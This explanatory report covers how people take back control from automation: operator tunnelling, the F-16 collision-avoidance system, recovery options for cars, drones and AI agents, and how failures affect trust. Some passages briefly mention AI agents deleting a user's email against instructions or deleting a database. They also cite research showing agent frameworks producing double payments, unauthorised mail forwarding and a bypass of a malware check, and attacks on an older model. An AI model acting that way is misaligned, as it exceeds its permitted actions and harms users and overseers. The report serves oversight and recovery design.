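Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment in which most operators, unlike the pilots and Yue, did not know that something was opposing them. Thirteen people supervised a ground robot as it searched for targets. The robot navigated by itself until it detected a target, and then the operator took manual control to identify the target through a video display.

While the operator was doing this, the experimenter triggered a battery failure. A safety procedure took over the robot and began to drive it back to base. On the operator's screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the driving mode label blinked twice as it switched from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared in green.

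Nine of the 13 operators did not understand what was happening. Eye-tracking showed that they had not looked at any relevant part of the screen. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept heading home, so each repeatedly took the steering from the other. Tessier and Dehais call the operators' narrowed focus "attentional tunnelling" and their persistence with a failing plan "perseveration".

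These operators were concentrating hard on the job they had been given, and the conflict seems to have made them concentrate harder. Tessier and Dehais think this creates a vicious circle, in which an operator absorbed in the conflict misses the information that would explain it, understands the situation less well, and gets further into conflict. More alarms may not help, because the operator is already ignoring alarms.

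Their second experiment, with 11 people, removed information instead of adding it. When the battery failed, a message replaced the video display for four seconds, telling operators that the robot was returning to base because of the failure. Nine operators immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

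The experiments had strikingly different results, but the comparison has limits. The alarms in the first were easy to overlook and announced a failure in green text, an odd color for a warning, so a better ordinary alarm might have worked too. Taking away the video was safe because the robot could drive itself, but doing the same to a driver steering around a pedestrian could be fatal. The two operators who carried on might also have been right about the battery, so yielding to the machine is not always correct.

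Tessier and Dehais also tried to detect tunnelling automatically, by combining heart rate with measures of how much of the screen the operator was looking at. They give two examples, one operator who missed the conflict and one who noticed it, and the software's ratings matched what the researchers had observed in both. Two examples are too few to show how often such software would raise a false alarm or miss real tunnelling.

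The first officer of the Lion Air flight may have experienced something similar. While reading the airspeed checklist, the first officer answered an instruction from air traffic control only after the controller had called twice more. But nobody recorded where the first officer was looking, and a heavy workload would explain the delay just as well.

### A takeover that pilots accept

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or passed out under high acceleration. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force added it to its F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base.

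In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre that reached 8.4 times the force of gravity. The F-16 entered a steep descent, and Auto-GCAS recovered it. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the declassified cockpit video. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that the system had saved four lives by September 2016.

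The unconscious student was giving no commands for the machine to override. A disoriented pilot is a harder case, because the pilot may be awake and steering towards the ground. Auto-GCAS then acts against the pilot's commands but in line with the pilot's wish to stay alive. Pilots can also switch the system off, so those who leave it on have accepted in advance that it may overrule them. This makes the takeover closer to a planned handover than to what happened on the two 737 MAX flights.

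The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system knew that pilots might reject a system that took control away from them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that damaged aircraft or spoiled missions would soon be switched off and could no longer prevent collisions.

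To avoid impeding pilots, the designers had to find out how late a rescue could begin. They asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety. The ratings showed whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the pilots' comfort limit, before which a rescue would be a nuisance, and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground. If pilots would object to a rescue more than 2 seconds before impact became unavoidable, and the system needed a margin of half a second, it would have 1.5 seconds in which to act.

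Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They gave false alarms, could not help an unconscious pilot, and relied on a disoriented one to choose the right response. Auto-GCAS still cues the pilot with two arrows on the display that move toward each other as a rescue approaches.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in flight tests, and the arrows, which let them anticipate when the system would act. The rescue was also familiar, because pilots learn to level the wings and pull up hard.

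MCAS differed on nearly all of these points. It acted without warning, the Lion Air crew had never heard of it, and it intervened repeatedly because of a false reading. The comparison suggests that pilots can accept a machine that overrules them if it does so rarely, briefly and for a reason they recognise. It can't show which of these features matters most, because the two systems differ in all of them.

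The interviews also have limits. The 15 test pilots knew the system far better than a newly trained squadron pilot would, and they had watched it work, so they did not have the same doubt about whether it would save them as a pilot who has only read about it. The researchers looked for themes in the pilots' answers but did not measure how much each factor changed their trust.

Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots might trust Auto-GCAS too much. The designers intended it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. A pilot who expects the system to step in might fly lower or more aggressively, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can fly. If the 98% figure held, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many such emergencies before the number of crashes returned to its old level.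 But the figure might not hold for pilots who deliberately fly at the edge of what the system can handle, because it was designed for emergencies that pilots got into unintentionally.

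## What makes a recovery option adequate

A recovery option is a prepared way to respond after an operator loses control of a system. It can return control to a person, bring the system to a fallback state (a stable, lower-risk condition) without anyone's help, or undo the resulting damage. For example, Auto-GCAS pulls an F-16 away from the ground and then hands it back to the pilot.

A recovery option may achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. Summer Yue regained control of her email by shutting down the agent's processes, but that could not bring back any messages it had deleted. A robotaxi that pulls onto the hard shoulder has reached a fallback state, but its passenger still can't drive it. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup has undone the damage, but it may soon have to restore it again if the agent that deleted it is still running.

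### Returning control to a person

Manual reversion is a return from automatic to manual control. The pilot first disconnects the automation, because otherwise they have to look for the fault while counteracting the computer's inputs, as the Lion Air crew did. The pilot then checks that the automation has stopped, takes over through controls that work without it, and steadies the aircraft before investigating the cause. On some airliners, including the 737, cables let pilots move important control surfaces by hand if hydraulic power fails.

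The remaining controls also have to be good enough for the job. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently disconnected the motor that MCAS was using, but the hand-operated wheel seems to have been too hard to turn at the plane's speed.

A firm can take over from its invoice agent in much the same way. It blocks the agent's access to the bank, checks that no payments are waiting in a queue, and has a clerk pay suppliers through the bank's website. If only the agent has a login, the firm cannot switch back to paying manually.

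### Reaching a fallback state

For a car, the usual fallback state is the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car reaches it in four steps:

1. It detects a serious failure or recognises that it is reaching the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for.
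2. It warns its occupants and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
3. It slows down and heads for the safest place it can reach, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe.
4. It stops, and stays there until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

Passengers must have a way to request this manoeuvre. If the car has a remote operator, the operator can also request it but may not drive the car. Once the car has stopped, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

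The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that still have a driver but can keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The system first signals the driver to take over, and must make this request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it can start at once if there is a severe failure. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car cannot move again without manual input.

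A drone that loses contact with its operator follows a lost-link procedure. Typically, when no valid signal has arrived for a set time, it holds its position and tries to reconnect. If that fails, it climbs to a preset height to clear obstacles, flies to a home point and lands. The operator chooses the height and the home point before takeoff, so the procedure can fail if there is a new crane on the route or if the home point was a boat that has since moved. The drone also needs enough battery to get home. From 3 km away, a drone that flies at 15 m/s takes 200 seconds in still air and 300 seconds against a 5 m/s headwind, so a four-minute reserve would be enough in still air but not against that wind.

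An independent shutdown uses a separate device or person to take away the machine's ability to act. For example, a monitor with its own sensor cuts the power or closes a valve if the machine exceeds a limit, and keeps the machine off until someone resets it. For an invoice agent, the bank can revoke the agent's login, which works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The firm must also cancel scheduled tasks and shut down any copies of the agent that have their own logins.

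Cutting the power puts a machine in a fallback state only if the machine is safe without power. A robot arm holding a heavy part may drop it, so designers often fit brakes that clamp when the power fails.

### Undoing damage

Software can sometimes reverse a mistake completely. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details by mistake. The firm can undo this exactly if it has kept the old details, the clerk can re-enter them on their own, and no payment or message with the wrong details has gone out.

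Rollback is a kind of recovery that returns a system to a saved state. Before an agent acts, the firm using it saves the current state and confirms that the save worked. After a mistake, the firm stops the agent and any other programs the agent has started, so that nothing keeps changing the files. It then compares the current state with the saved one, restores what it can, and checks the result before letting the agent resume.

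Skipping the comparison can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of restoring a text file that an agent had edited, including cases where someone else had changed the file afterwards. Restoring the whole saved copy erased that person's changes. Merging the versions kept the changes if they were in a different paragraph, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. In another test, deleting a database table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the saved state would have found nothing wrong. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often such losses happen in practice.

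Restoring the agent itself can also cause harm. If an agent pays a supplier and then crashes, the firm might restart it from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent then has no record of the payment and pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research on five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payment after a rollback, as well as unauthorised mail forwarding and a way around a malware check. To avoid repeating actions after a rollback, the framework needs a separate record of which ones have already reached the outside world.

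After a recovery, the agent's memory also needs to match its environment. If the firm restores only the files, the agent may treat work that no longer exists as finished. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

When a firm cannot exactly restore the earlier state, it can try to compensate, for example by asking a supplier to return a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Planarian that records a compensating action for each step and carries out those actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, and a request for repayment is unlikely to succeed if the recipient is a fraudster.

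### Five tests of adequacy

The ways in which these methods fail suggest five tests for any recovery option.

| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| It does not depend on the part that failed | The stop order goes through an agent that has lost its instructions |
| It fits the time available | The driver needs eight seconds and has seven |
| Someone has the authority and skill to use it | Only an administrator on holiday can revoke the agent's login |
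| It ends in a stable state | The car stops on a level crossing |
| People have rehearsed it | Nobody has ever tried to restore the backup, and it is empty |

The decision to start recovering also has to be independent of the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool to return to an earlier state when it judges that its approach is no longer worth continuing. The agent keeps a lesson about what went wrong. This can help an agent that recognises its own mistake, but it wouldn't have helped Yue, because an agent that doesn't know it is breaking an instruction has no reason to use the tool.

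The time available to act runs from the start of the failure to the point where harm becomes unavoidable, and part of it passes before anyone notices the failure. If an agent can empty a database in nine seconds, a stop button would have to work within those nine seconds. A backup stored elsewhere may be adequate even if restoring it takes a day, because the harm comes mainly from losing the data for good.

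A person's presence is weak evidence that they have the authority and skill to intervene. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or using a control. Blinking suggests that the driver is awake, but not that they are ready to drive. Yekta and Schöning (2024), in *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that fallback drivers make people trust self-driving vehicles more but may not make the vehicles safer in an emergency.

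The authority to stop a system and the authority to restart it can belong to different people. Any clerk might be allowed to suspend the invoice agent, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm, while only a manager who has seen the cause can switch it back on. Similarly, under the car rules, a passenger can ask for a stop at any time, but the car may leave its stopped state only after a check confirms that the problem has gone.

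Rehearsing a recovery shows whether its steps work together. If each of five steps independently works 90% of the time, the whole sequence works only 59% of the time. A firm could connect a copy of its invoice agent to a fake bank and make the copy pay the wrong suppliers. The firm could then time how long staff take to notice, revoke the login, list the payments and restore the records. It should also practise switching from the backup arrangement to normal operation, since the recovery is incomplete until staff can do that safely.

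### A car with seven seconds left

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the time test can determine which option is adequate. A car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when it detects that the conditions it can handle end in 210 metres, which is 7 seconds away at that speed. The driver is reading and needs 8 seconds to resume driving safely.

In 8 seconds the car would travel 240 metres, so it would be 30 metres past its limit before the driver was ready. A handover at constant speed is therefore not an adequate recovery, even if the driver has their hands on the wheel after three seconds.

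The car can recover by slowing itself down. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 4 m/s², this is

30² ÷ (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres

Stopping takes 7.5 seconds, longer than the original 7, but the car covers less ground each second as it slows. It has 97.5 metres to spare, so it can wait at most 3.25 seconds for the driver before it must begin to brake. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it can wait at most 2.75 seconds.

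Braking also gives the driver more time. If the car starts to brake after 3.25 seconds and the driver is ready after 8 seconds, the car will have slowed to 11 m/s by then and be about 15 metres short of its limit. The driver can then take over or let the car finish stopping.

Automatic braking isn't always adequate either. On a slippery road where the car can decelerate at only 2 m/s², it would need 225 metres to stop and would overshoot by 15 metres even if it braked at once. To be safe, it would have to drive more slowly in such weather or detect its limits from further away.

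UN Regulation No. 157 sets different rules for when a car must ask the driver to take over, depending on whether the reason is known in advance. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. Because it must wait at least ten seconds after asking before it starts the final stop, a car holding 30 m/s would have to ask at least 412.5 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. It may slow down while it waits for the driver to respond, and in this example it would have to.

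### Cases where stopping or undoing is not possible

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback state is controlled flight towards a landing. That state is stable only while the fuel lasts. A crew that has 60 minutes of fuel and is 35 minutes from a suitable runway can spend at most 25 minutes investigating a fault, or 15 if they want to land with ten minutes of fuel left. For an aircraft, the fourth test must mean that the fallback state lasts long enough to reach a safer one. A hospital ventilator is similar, because switching it off would kill the patient. Staff need a hand-operated bag within reach and the training to use it until they can connect another machine.

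Stopping is not always safe, even for a car. A robotaxi that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel or in front of a fire engine may meet the definition of a minimal risk condition and still put people in danger. The EU rule that lets an operator instruct a stopped car to move away slowly helps only if the car can still move and an operator is available.

A sent message can't be recalled once someone has read it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. An email program that holds each message for 30 seconds offers a recovery option, but only for mistakes that someone notices in that time. Afterwards, the sender can only limit the consequences, and how well that works depends on what the message contained. If it contained a password, changing the password before anyone uses it makes the leaked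 one useless, but no similar step can make a patient's leaked medical record private again.

### How trust affects the recovery a system needs

People have less evidence about a new system, so they should assume that it may fail more often and prepare to recover more of the loss. For example, suppose a serious error by the invoice agent costs £1,000 and the firm will accept an expected loss of £1 per batch. The upper limits in the table come from the 3/n rule for a record without failures.

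| Batches without a serious error | Upper limit on failure rate | Expected loss without recovery | Share of loss that recovery must prevent or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | £10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | £3 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | £1 | None |

The firm in the last row, with 3,000 good batches, may still need its backups, because firms tend to give a trusted agent more to do. If this firm raises the agent's spending limit so that an error could cost £10,000, recovery must again cover 90% of the loss. A strongly trusted agent may therefore need as much recovery as a weakly trusted one, because its errors could cost more.

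The rule that less trust requires more recovery also fails when harm is irreversible. No recovery option can reverse a death, so a system that might cause one needs protection that works beforehand, such as a speed limit or a physical barrier. If no such protection is good enough, the operator should not use the system, even if it can be shut down quickly afterwards.

The recovery mechanism can also fail, perhaps for the same reason as the main system. Suppose a car's automation fails once in 1,000 trips and its backup fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 100,000 trips. But if one in ten of the automation's failures also disables the backup, for example because they share a power supply, both will fail about once in 9,200 trips. Giving the backup its own power supply would then help much more than improving its reliability in other ways, which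 would barely help.

A recovery mechanism can also act when it shouldn't. A car that stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm creates a danger.

Other people may also abuse a recovery option. Remote access like Yutong's might let someone halt a whole fleet of buses, so adding a remote stop could make an untrusted system less safe. An operator can reduce the risk by letting one person stop one bus but requiring two people to approve a command to the whole fleet. But the second approval takes time, so it might come too late if a bad update affected every bus at once.

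### Standards and vehicle rules

The engineering association IEEE (2024) has published a *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, IEEE 7009-2024. According to its abstract, the standard includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system can fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving systems that do badly. A scale suits the problem better than a pass mark, since a system might recover well from a broken sensor and badly from a lost connection. Such a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

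In Europe, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If the link can't be recovered, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air or on the ground. The regulation lets the maker choose the method, so operators still need to know whether their drone will hover, return or land where it is.

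International rules for driverless cars are close to taking effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that they would require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to monitor how their cars perform after sale. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to member countries on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The United States belongs to a separate agreement, which has its own version of the rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement would still have to write the rules into its own law and could decline to.

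The drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a car must reach. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, which are very different places to be stranded. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the draft required no report when a car stopped in an unsafe location or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. Unless regulators require such reports, a car that often stops in a live lane could appear to recover well. Under another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car must aim for a safe stopping place whether or not its design relies on a person as the fallback.

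The EU's new rules on automated valet parking come closer to testing recovery directly. Until March 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year under the EU's small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets requirements for lifting that limit for valet parking. Testers must override the moving car from outside and from inside, and show that it can leave its stopped state. The operating manual must name the people responsible for each role and include strategies for unexpected incidents. But the tests cover the manufacturer's design, and a car park's staff could still face their first real incident without having practised.

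### Recovery for AI agents

Few researchers have built recovery into AI agents that keep a lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found that only 27 (6%) offered any kind of rollback, whether restoring the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, or undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects was the rarest kind. The survey covers research, not commercial products, which may have ordinary backups. According to the survey, rollback is hard to add later because the agent must record what it would need to reverse an action at the time it acts, and few systems keep such records.

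Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use. The tools came from 20 servers, which connect agents to services such as databases and payment systems. The researchers put 333 in the lowest-risk class, which includes tools that only read data. Of the other 203, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class.

These labels are drafts, and their review was weak. One of the two authors rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. These ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. The draft had placed 31 of the tools selected for review in the exact-restoration class, but the reviewer left only two there. Some of the disagreement concerned who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. The true proportion of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, but users may easily be able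 to recover less than a tool's label indicates.

When a mistake would be hard to undo, a system can instead ask a person before acting. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval software to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In all 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the software would have asked for approval before that action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, would have done so in 18. The software caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak information. In ordinary runs, the software and the simpler rule would each have asked about 1.6 times per run. Nobody tested whether a person would have refused the harmful actions, and a tired reviewer might have approved many of them.

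A small industry survey suggests that companies also rely more on approval than on recovery. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on 25 technology and security leaders surveyed by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. All 19 who had agents in production required human involvement in high-risk actions. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI or an agent, so at least 15 of the 19 relied on human involvement without having tested what they would do if it failed. Eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what their agents had done across different systems, which they would need to do before undoing those actions.

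The survey is a reason to investigate further, but not a reliable measure of the industry. TheCUBE Research conducted it for theCUBE's own summit on AI security and resilience, so the organisers had an interest in finding a problem to discuss. It also covered only 25 leaders. Even if they had been chosen at random, the share of companies that had tested an incident could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

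## What failures and recoveries do to trust

When an agent deletes a firm's database and the firm restores it from a backup, the firm learns that the agent can delete a database and that the backup works. It then has reason to trust the agent less, but also to worry less about the agent's mistakes. A single rating of "trust in the system" would not show both changes.

### The machine, oneself and the arrangement

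A person who supervises a machine can trust the machine, their own ability to step in, and the whole arrangement, including its recovery options. Trust in the arrangement is close to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call global trust.

One event can change a person's trust in an agent, in their own checking and in the overall arrangement in different directions. Suppose an invoice agent prepares a £400 payment to a fraudster who has copied a supplier's logo. The clerk glances at the payment and approves it, but the bank holds payments to new accounts for a day, and its staff block this one. The clerk now has reason to trust both the agent and their own checking less, since both missed the fraud. But they have reason to trust the overall arrangement more, because the bank's hold worked. If the clerk had spotted the fraud, they would have gained confidence in their own checking but learned nothing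 about the bank's.

People's confidence in themselves affects how much they rely on automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites experiments in which operators used automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Someone who accepts wrong advice may therefore trust the machine too much, themselves too little, or both, as *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) argues. Self-confidence can also rise without good reason. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planning events grew more confident in themselves after declining an AI system's advice. Finishing the task alone may have shown them that they could do it, but not that they would notice the AI's mistakes.

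*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in several parties after one event. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic correction from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

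Participants still trusted advisors less after an error and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching the error, and their ratings of the advisor and assistant as a team changed less consistently. Trust seemed to fall more when the advisor had no AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant. In this study a machine corrected a person, and people might react differently when a person corrects a machine. The assistant was also always right, and participants' degrees did not depend on the schedule.

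### Trust during an automated drive

Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany measured how trust in a self-driving car changed over time. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself on a motorway and overtook slower vehicles. The researchers paused the simulation after each overtaking manoeuvre and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 31 people experienced seven manoeuvres, with a takeover request between the second and third. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned before the fourth rating. It sounded an alert, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder, and the participant briefly drove manually before the automation resumed.

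The second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests and varied what participants knew beforehand. Some heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Others also learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with its sensors, and they went through a practice malfunction and safe stop before the drive.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later | Last rating of the drive |
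|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction (15 people) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, little information (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, detailed information (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, little information (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
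| Second experiment, malfunction, detailed information (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

For groups without a malfunction, the table gives ratings from the same points in the drive.

Trust grew while the car drove without trouble. In the first experiment, trust in the group without a malfunction rose from 4.88 at the start of the drive to 5.72 at the end, an increase of 0.69 standard deviations. In the comparable group in the second experiment, trust rose by 0.79 standard deviations.

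The takeover request caused a small drop in average trust across both groups, from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust returned to 5.52 after the next manoeuvre (p = 0.025, partial η² = 0.16, meaning this pattern accounted for 16% of the variation left after allowing for other effects). A second request came after the last manoeuvre, and trust had not recovered by the final rating. Repeated requests may do lasting harm to trust, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

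The malfunction caused a larger dip, and trust recovered within one manoeuvre (p = 0.001, partial η² = 0.51). The same pattern appeared in the second experiment among participants with little information (p = 0.039, partial η² = 0.36). By the end of the drive, neither group's trust differed significantly from that of the comparable group without a malfunction. The questionnaire given just after the malfunction was longer, which may explain why trust also dipped slightly in some of the other groups then.

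Participants with detailed information showed no significant dip in trust after the malfunction. The warning also did little to lower initial trust, which averaged 5.19 before the drive with detailed information and 5.33 without it (p = 0.630). This is a good reason to tell drivers about a car's weaknesses. But the researchers did not directly test whether the two malfunction groups reacted differently, and each group had only about a dozen people. The informed group had also practised a safe stop, so the information alone may not explain the result.

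Drivers soon trusted the car as much as before, although they had just learned that its sensors could fail. Nobody had fixed the car, and another white lorry might have caused the same fault. The drivers' renewed trust could still be reasonable, because they had also seen the car stop safely. The ratings can't show whether they had forgiven the sensors or gained trust in the fallback. Nobody faced real danger, and a malfunction that nearly caused a crash might have had a more lasting effect.

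### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang and colleagues tracked trust more closely, over 40 trials with 75 people. Participants first studied 150 pictures. On each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

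| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did. When the participant was right both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2, a difference in size of 0.62 standard deviations. When the participant was wrong both times, the difference was 0.66 standard deviations.

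If an aid is usually right, someone who updates their estimate of its accuracy sensibly will react more to a failure than to a success, so a stronger reaction to failures is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose a person has seen the aid get 8 out of 10 trials right and estimates its accuracy at 80%. Another success raises the estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82%, whereas a failure lowers it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The failure moves the estimate four times as far because it is more surprising. Participants' final trust also tracked the aid's accuracy, averaging 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 in the three groups.

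The final outcome's influence on trust is harder to defend. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one (d = 0.36), even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, so part of the gap may exist because those who ignored it already expected less of it. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who catches an error may judge the machine too kindly.

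### Recovering from a teammate's errors

Recovering from a failure often takes longer than changing an answer. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) studied 22 teams that each flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer. They believed their pilot was a computer, but it was an experimenter who followed a script with a limited vocabulary.

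Each team flew ten 40-minute missions, split between two sessions one or two weeks apart. Every mission after the first included one automation failure, in which a participant's display stopped working properly, and one autonomy failure, in which the pilot gave wrong information or did the wrong thing. Teams had about 400 seconds to recover from each. To correct the pilot, the participants had to notice its odd behaviour and keep sending it the right instructions.

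Trust in the pilot fell between the end of the first session and the end of the second (p = 0.033). The drop looks like calibration, since the pilot kept making mistakes. Teams with moderate trust recovered from more of the pilot's failures, and trust explained about 12% of the variation in recovery (R² = 0.12). Trust in the pilot did not help predict recovery from display failures, which seems sensible because the pilot had not caused them.

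A plausible explanation is that people who trust a teammate too much are slow to notice its errors, while those who trust it too little stop working with it. But participants rated their trust after each session, so successful recoveries may have led to moderate trust rather than the reverse. Demir and colleagues also treated ratings from the same person or team as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

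Patterns in the teams' messages explained more of the variation in recovery from pilot failures than trust did (R² = 0.28). Teams whose members tended to send messages at the same times trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures. Lively communication with a machine may therefore not indicate that a team can correct it.

### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Designers often try to win back trust after a failure. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with doing nothing. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The University of Michigan describes earlier work by the same researchers in which no apology,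 denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three failures.

Some individual experiments found larger effects. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. After the robot showed a sad face and apologized, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In an information task, trust recovered 38% of the loss after the apology. Both percentages come from comparing trust before and after the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

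The content of the message also affects how well trust recovers. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021) found that trust recovered significantly only when an apology expressed regret, and recovered more when it also included an explanation. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a partner led participants into a hazard. Participants regained their trust in its ability, integrity and goodwill when it said it had failed to detect the danger, but only their trust in its ability when it said it had knowingly chosen a fast but risky route.

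Most of these studies measure whether trust increases without testing whether it should. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act meant to enhance trust. An apology is no evidence that the robot will perform better next time, so a higher rating afterwards does not show that trust is better calibrated. Explanations can also mislead. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study in which blaming external factors restored trust most effectively. That would give a manufacturer that wanted high ratings a reason to blame the weather for a software fault. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which explaining why a system might err increased trust and reliance even when they were not warranted.

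Explanations can improve calibration if designers use them selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with low trust received explanations supporting the AI's advice. In these cases, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% and decisions became 10% to 19% more accurate. Always showing explanations did not produce similar gains, and it made decisions less accurate in a diagnosis task.

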